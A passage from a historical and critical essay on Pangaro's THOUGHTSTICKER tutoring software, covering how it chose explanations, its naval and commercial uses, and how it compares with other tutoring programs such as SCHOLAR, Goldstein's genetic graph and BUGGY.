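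In one alternative, he made every topic repel every other, which prevented any two from merging and so removed all ambiguity. He rejected this version because it assumed knowledge of the map as a whole, and he rejected others partly because they did not show the properties that the theory predicted. That is a reasonable way to build a faithful model of Lp, but it means he chose the model partly because it agreed with the theory.

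The simulation does show that a program can often find the conflicts defined by the Rule of Genoa by following forces between neighbouring topics, without comparing whole groups. This matters to Pask's theory, in which a system can produce new distinctions for itself only if conflict arises inside it. But the simulation does not produce those distinctions. When CASTE and PLATO merged, Pangaro had to supply the extra topics, just as RG had to supply Mars.

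Pangaro suggested that researchers could measure how the number of topics in a statement affects how quickly people notice a conflict, and use the results to set the strength of the forces in the simulation. If the same settings then predicted how quickly new subjects noticed conflicts in new statements, that would be some evidence for the simulation as a model of thought. The thesis reports no such experiment.

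## Pangaro's tutoring software, its rivals and its successors (1983 to 2026)

The Lisp version of THOUGHTSTICKER, which Pangaro's company wrote for the Symbolics computer, had a separate part called the Tutoring Module, or Browser, where students learned from the map of a subject. It displayed a short explanation in which the topics worked as links. A box appeared around a topic only when the mouse came near it, because Pangaro's team had tried highlighting the links permanently and found it distracting.

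When a student clicked on a topic, the program looked up every coherence that contained it, chose one and displayed the author's text for it. Two students could therefore click on the same word and read different explanations.

### How the program chose an explanation

Pangaro's 2001 memoir, *THOUGHTSTICKER*, describes three records that guided the choice. The User Profile placed the student in a category the author defined, such as novice or expert. The User History listed the topics and explanations the student had already seen, including those from earlier sessions. The User Model recorded how the student liked to learn, for example from examples first or by finishing one area before starting another. It could also record the student's purpose, since a student who only wanted the name of one command didn't need the whole course.

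The program used these records to estimate how much uncertainty each explanation would present to the student, and it generally tried to keep that uncertainty low. Pangaro mentions about twenty measures, some overlapping, and lists seven, including the number of topics in the explanation and the share of those topics that the student already understands. The program also took into account whether the student had seen the explanation before, whether an analogy would suit them, and whether they wanted to study the material in depth or just scan it.

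In a constructed example based on Pask's heat engine, suppose that "efficiency" belongs to two coherences, {efficiency, work, heat} and {efficiency, temperature difference, absolute temperature}. Anna already understands work and heat, while Ben understands the two temperature topics. Both click on "efficiency". The program shows Anna that efficiency is work done divided by heat used, because she understands two of the three topics in the first coherence and none in the second. Ben understands none in the first and two in the second, so the program shows him the explanation based on temperatures.

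If Anna clicks on "efficiency" again, the measures conflict. She understands most of the topics in the first explanation, which counts in its favour, but she has just read it, which counts against it. Pangaro doesn't explain how the program weighed the measures against each other, so we can't work out what she would see next.

The author also has to write enough explanations to choose from. If only one coherence contains "efficiency", Anna and Ben will read the same text whatever their records contain. The map also limits how many explanations are possible. In a map of 35 topics with three to a statement, each of the other 34 topics can appear with "efficiency" only once without conflict. Each statement uses two of them, so a click on "efficiency" can lead to at most 17 explanations.

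Pangaro recognised that a program that always suits the student may never challenge them. A student who learns only from examples might benefit from struggling with a general principle. He considered adding functions that would sometimes choose a harder explanation, but his team didn't get around to it.

In a bigger departure from CASTE, the Lisp version did not require a working model as proof of understanding. It could test students, and Pangaro considered a test more reliable than a record of what the student had seen, but the program used both. A student could browse a long way without explaining anything. Pask's best results came from students who had to explain every topic, so those results aren't evidence for this looser way of learning.

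### A medium or a participant

Pangaro calls the software "the medium for the conversation, not a participant" in his October 1987 product description, *THOUGHTSTICKER*. An author stores thoughts in the computer in a fixed form, and they become active again when a student interprets them. On this view, the author and the student are conversing even if they never meet, and the program doesn't need to understand their conversation.

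That differs from Pask's account in *Conversation Theory*, where the student converses with the program that applies the rules. It is also hard to reconcile with Pangaro's own description of the authoring tools as nearly a "conversational protagonist". "Medium" seems the better word, since the program did not interpret the sentences. But the conversation is rather one-sided, because an absent author can't listen to a student's explanation and ask how they arrived at it. The student can reply only by taking the author's role and adding a statement or rejecting an existing one.

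### A naval game and a $100,000 computer

The most ambitious use of the software was the Expertise Tutor, a prototype for the Admiralty. It taught HUNKS, a simulation in which opposing commanders move fleets and fire missiles. Pangaro explains in his thesis that THOUGHTSTICKER supplied facts about the game, such as its rules and the types of vessel. A second program, Scott Henderson's SEEKER, dealt with tactics. It linked the current state of the game to sentence-like instructions that produced commands. Henderson also used it to build a computer player. The student could move between the facts, the tactics and the game itself.

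In the Expertise Tutor, the left mouse button also meant "Do" and the right button meant "What", so a student could either carry out a command or ask about it. Pangaro reports favourable results but says the project left no room to study the idea properly. The tutor came closer to CASTE's modelling facility than any other system his company built, because a student who had misunderstood a tactic could try it and watch it fail.

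For the US Army Research Institute, the company connected THOUGHTSTICKER to a videodisc player to demonstrate training in vehicle identification. For Symbolics, it turned an introductory workbook into a course on using the computer. When the course reached the text editor, the editor opened on the screen and the student could try each command. The Niagara Mohawk power company wanted a record of design changes during the construction of nuclear plants. Staff came and went over the years, and federal rules required the utility to justify every change as safe. THOUGHTSTICKER appealed to the utility mainly because it kept track of who had entered what, and when.

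None of this led to commercial success. A demonstration took at least two hours, and the first hour covered features such as links and menus that few visitors had seen before. In an introduction he later added to the product description, Pangaro wrote that visitors always ended by asking what the computer cost. He told them about $100,000, and "that was it, demo over". He protested that the software could move to other machines, which was plausible because it was written in Common Lisp, a standard version of Lisp. He also proposed that one Symbolics computer could serve a network of cheaper student terminals, but neither argument worked.

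The price of the computer may not have been the only obstacle, since a customer would also have had to find someone willing to write the course. Authors using the full version needed to know some of Pask's theory. At the Army institute's request, Pangaro wrote a simpler interface called Naive THOUGHTSTICKER, which asked its questions one at a time. He thought it excellent for students but less successful for authors. New authors couldn't foresee the consequences of their answers, and experienced ones lost patience when they already knew what they wanted to change.

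Buyers also had little evidence that the software taught better than cheaper alternatives. Pangaro called it the most effective system of its kind on any hardware and claimed it made authoring much more efficient. His colleague Walter Lee compared its cost-effectiveness with that of other methods, but Pangaro gives none of Lee's figures. The Army institute commissioned the videodisc connection in 1986 for experiments that would compare THOUGHTSTICKER with classroom teaching and ordinary computer-based instruction. Pangaro gives no results from these experiments in the product description or the memoir.

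He does cite a conference paper by Marilyn Sue Bogner (1986), whose title describes it as an evaluation of CASTE. He mentions it briefly as independent confirmation of Pask's ideas about learning style, again without figures. Even a strong result about learning styles would not show that students learned faster from the Lisp software or that authors wrote courses faster with it, so those claims still rest on the developer's word.

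### What other programs could work out

Pangaro also competed with artificial intelligence researchers, who had been building tutoring programs since about 1970. Unlike THOUGHTSTICKER, many of their programs could reach conclusions that no author had typed in.

Jaime Carbonell's SCHOLAR (1970) taught the geography of South America from a semantic network, in which labelled links connect the items. It used the network to answer students' questions in simple English, ask its own and mark the replies. If one link places Buenos Aires in Argentina and another places Argentina in South America, the program can conclude that Buenos Aires is in South America. An entailment mesh might contain {Buenos Aires, capital, Argentina}, but it doesn't record how the three are related, so a program can't draw such conclusions from it.

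Pangaro considered the labels a weakness. Designers could invent a new type of link whenever they got stuck, which shifted the real work to the program that interpreted the links. A mesh avoids this problem, and THOUGHTSTICKER could apply the same conflict check to geography, naval tactics or word processing. But he also claimed that semantic networks had no basis in cognition or empirical research, which is unfair. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian had tested predictions from such a network by timing people as they confirmed sentences about canaries and other animals. Later experiments found problems with their model, but Collins and Quillian had tested it on people, which Pangaro did not do with his simulation of Lp.

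The genetic graph devised by Ira Goldstein of MIT came closer to Pask's concerns because it represented how a learner gets from one idea to the next. Goldstein used it to teach Wumpus, a computer game in which the player hunts a monster through a network of caves. A draught signals a pit in a neighbouring cave, and a squeak signals bats. Gregory (1980), in *Man-Computer Studies Group Seminar Proceedings*, examined the graph alongside Lp for the Admiralty.

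The graph's nodes are rules of the game, and its links show how a learner might get from one rule to another. The rules for draughts and squeaks are analogous, and both are special cases of a general rule about warnings. Other links lead from a simple rule to a more refined one. Each student's copy of the graph recorded which rules they knew, what kinds of link they had used to learn them, and in what order. If a student had learned mostly by analogy, the program would tend to explain a new rule by analogy too. Pangaro's User Model did something close to this some years later.

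Goldstein's program could also learn about students from their play. An earlier version generated and ranked every possible move, and identified the rules behind each one. If a student missed a better move, the program counted this as evidence that they lacked the rule needed to see it. The genetic graph allowed a more careful judgement, based on five levels of expertise. The program also required more evidence before crediting a student with a rule that had few links to others, on the assumption that isolated rules are harder to learn. An entailment mesh has no component that plays the game, so it can't be used to evaluate a student's moves.

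The mesh offered several routes to a topic, so teaching could start from what a learner already knew. In one of Gregory's examples, Adam can derive a circle from compasses and a plane, from a fixed point and a length of string, or by slicing a tube. If Eve already understands tubes and slicing, he can start there. The links don't assume that she learns by analogy, refinement or any other particular process. Gregory saw this as an advantage over Goldstein's graph, which described learners in terms of Goldstein's theory. The Admiralty group wanted to represent each learner in the learner's own terms and then compare the result with the views of several experts.

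Gregory also doubted that the graph would work as well outside Wumpus. As players of that game improve, they recognise more moves as mistakes, until an expert has only one sensible move at each turn. A naval commander facing an intelligent opponent, by contrast, gains options with experience. Gregory also found some of Goldstein's definitions unclear, including the difference between refining a rule and specialising it. He expected similar trouble with "condense", an Lp operation that combines analogous topics into one at a higher level.

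Both approaches had difficulty with students' mistakes. An overlay represents a student's knowledge as the part of an expert's knowledge that the student has learned so far. Goldstein objected that beginners often hold a simplified version of a rule rather than a piece of the expert's version, and his five levels helped with this. Pangaro's User History was also essentially an overlay, since it marked off topics on the author's map. It could not record that a student had learned a topic wrongly.

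BUGGY, a program that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described in 1978, represented children's subtraction errors as faulty procedures. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 for 52 − 38, instead of 14. The same procedure gives 34 for 71 − 45, so a teacher can check the diagnosis with one more problem. BUGGY fits Pask's definition of a concept better than his own maps do. If a concept is a procedure in someone's mind, then a wrong concept is a wrong procedure, which BUGGY could run, while Pask's maps stored only valid explanations.

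Expert systems, which consist of if-then rules, could also deal with cases that their authors had not foreseen. In Pangaro's example, one rule infers a fire from heat and a triggered smoke detector, and another responds to a fire by turning on the sprinklers. MYCIN used such rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Pangaro objected that nobody had shown that people's knowledge consists of rules. This is a good reason to doubt an expert system as a model of the mind, but it matters less when the system is used to choose an antibiotic. His criticism of tutors that used rules such as "if the student fails tests A and B, topic X is not understood" was stronger, because such a rule can't distinguish a student who has misread two questions from one who has never grasped the topic.

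### Keeping each author's view

Pangaro's strongest argument for meshes was that they can preserve disagreement. THOUGHTSTICKER labelled every statement, and every rejection of a statement, with its author. Authors could use different names for the same topic, so one saw "knowledge" where another saw "knowables". This suits a subject like naval strategy, where two experienced officers may disagree and a student should hear both views.

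Some of this has little to do with meshes, however, since the designer of an expert system could also label each rule with its author and let users switch rules on or off. The mesh added a way to find possible disagreements from shared topics without interpreting the sentences. Pangaro accepted that the program could do nothing for two authors who used none of the same terms.

This generality meant that the program couldn't solve a problem in the subject or judge an answer in the student's own words. Suppose a student reads that efficiency is work divided by heat and calculates that an engine which takes in 100 joules and does 30 joules of work has an efficiency of 3.3. The mesh contains the right three topics but can't do the division. The program could catch the mistake only if the author attached a test or a simulation, as Pangaro's company did with the naval game.

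### Descendants and resemblances

Pask's influence on teaching is easiest to trace through Diana Laurillard. Pangaro cites a 1981 paper she wrote with G. J. Marante on computer-assisted learning in the light of Conversation Theory. Her conversational framework, set out in a 1993 book on university teaching, draws openly on Pask. In this framework, the teacher and student exchange descriptions of a topic. The student also acts in a setting the teacher has designed, then adjusts to the results. The pairing of explanation with action comes from Pask, but the framework is a guide to designing courses and needs neither an entailment mesh nor special software.

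Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician in Brussels, reviewed THOUGHTSTICKER in a paper for the same 2001 memorial collection as Pangaro's memoir, and extended entailment meshes into networks with directed links. He generalised the Rule of Genoa so that two nodes count as different only if their incoming or outgoing links differ. He also proposed that links on the Web could grow stronger as readers followed them, so that a network could change without an author having to answer questions about it. Ranulph Glanville, Pask's former student, and a colleague named Pak also built directly on Pask's meshes, developing what they called a Quasi Entailment Mesh.

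*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper on how people and AI agents might work together, describes entailment meshes as a way to represent knowledge but criticizes their limited ability to capture direction and cause. The criticism is mostly right. Pruning gives a mesh a direction for teaching, but that direction changes with the head topic, whereas fire causes smoke regardless of which one a student is trying to learn about.

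*Paskian Algebra* builds more directly on Pask's theory. It develops a sketch by Bernard Scott into a formal account of conversation for researchers who study communication between artificial agents. It continues Pask's work on what happens when participants share concepts, rather than Pangaro's work on tutoring software.

THOUGHTSTICKER resembled later Web browsers, but Pangaro names nobody who carried ideas from it to the Web. In his memoir, he claims that it had "all the components of modern Web browsers" about ten years before the Web became popular. The Lisp version did have clickable text and Back and Forward buttons. But Douglas Engelbart had demonstrated linked text in 1968, and Symbolics' own Document Examiner let users follow links through the company's manuals from 1985. THOUGHTSTICKER also lacked the common system of addresses that lets a Web page link to any other, regardless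 of who owns the computers that store them.

Pangaro's better claim is that the Web left out features that THOUGHTSTICKER had. A THOUGHTSTICKER link led to a choice of explanations, and a command called Jump used distance within the mesh to find a part of the subject connected to the current one but different enough to renew the user's interest. In 2001 Pangaro predicted that commercial software would become more personal in this way. Many websites now use a visitor's history to decide what to show next, but they usually rely on statistics about what people read and click, a method he thought inferior to a map an author had made.
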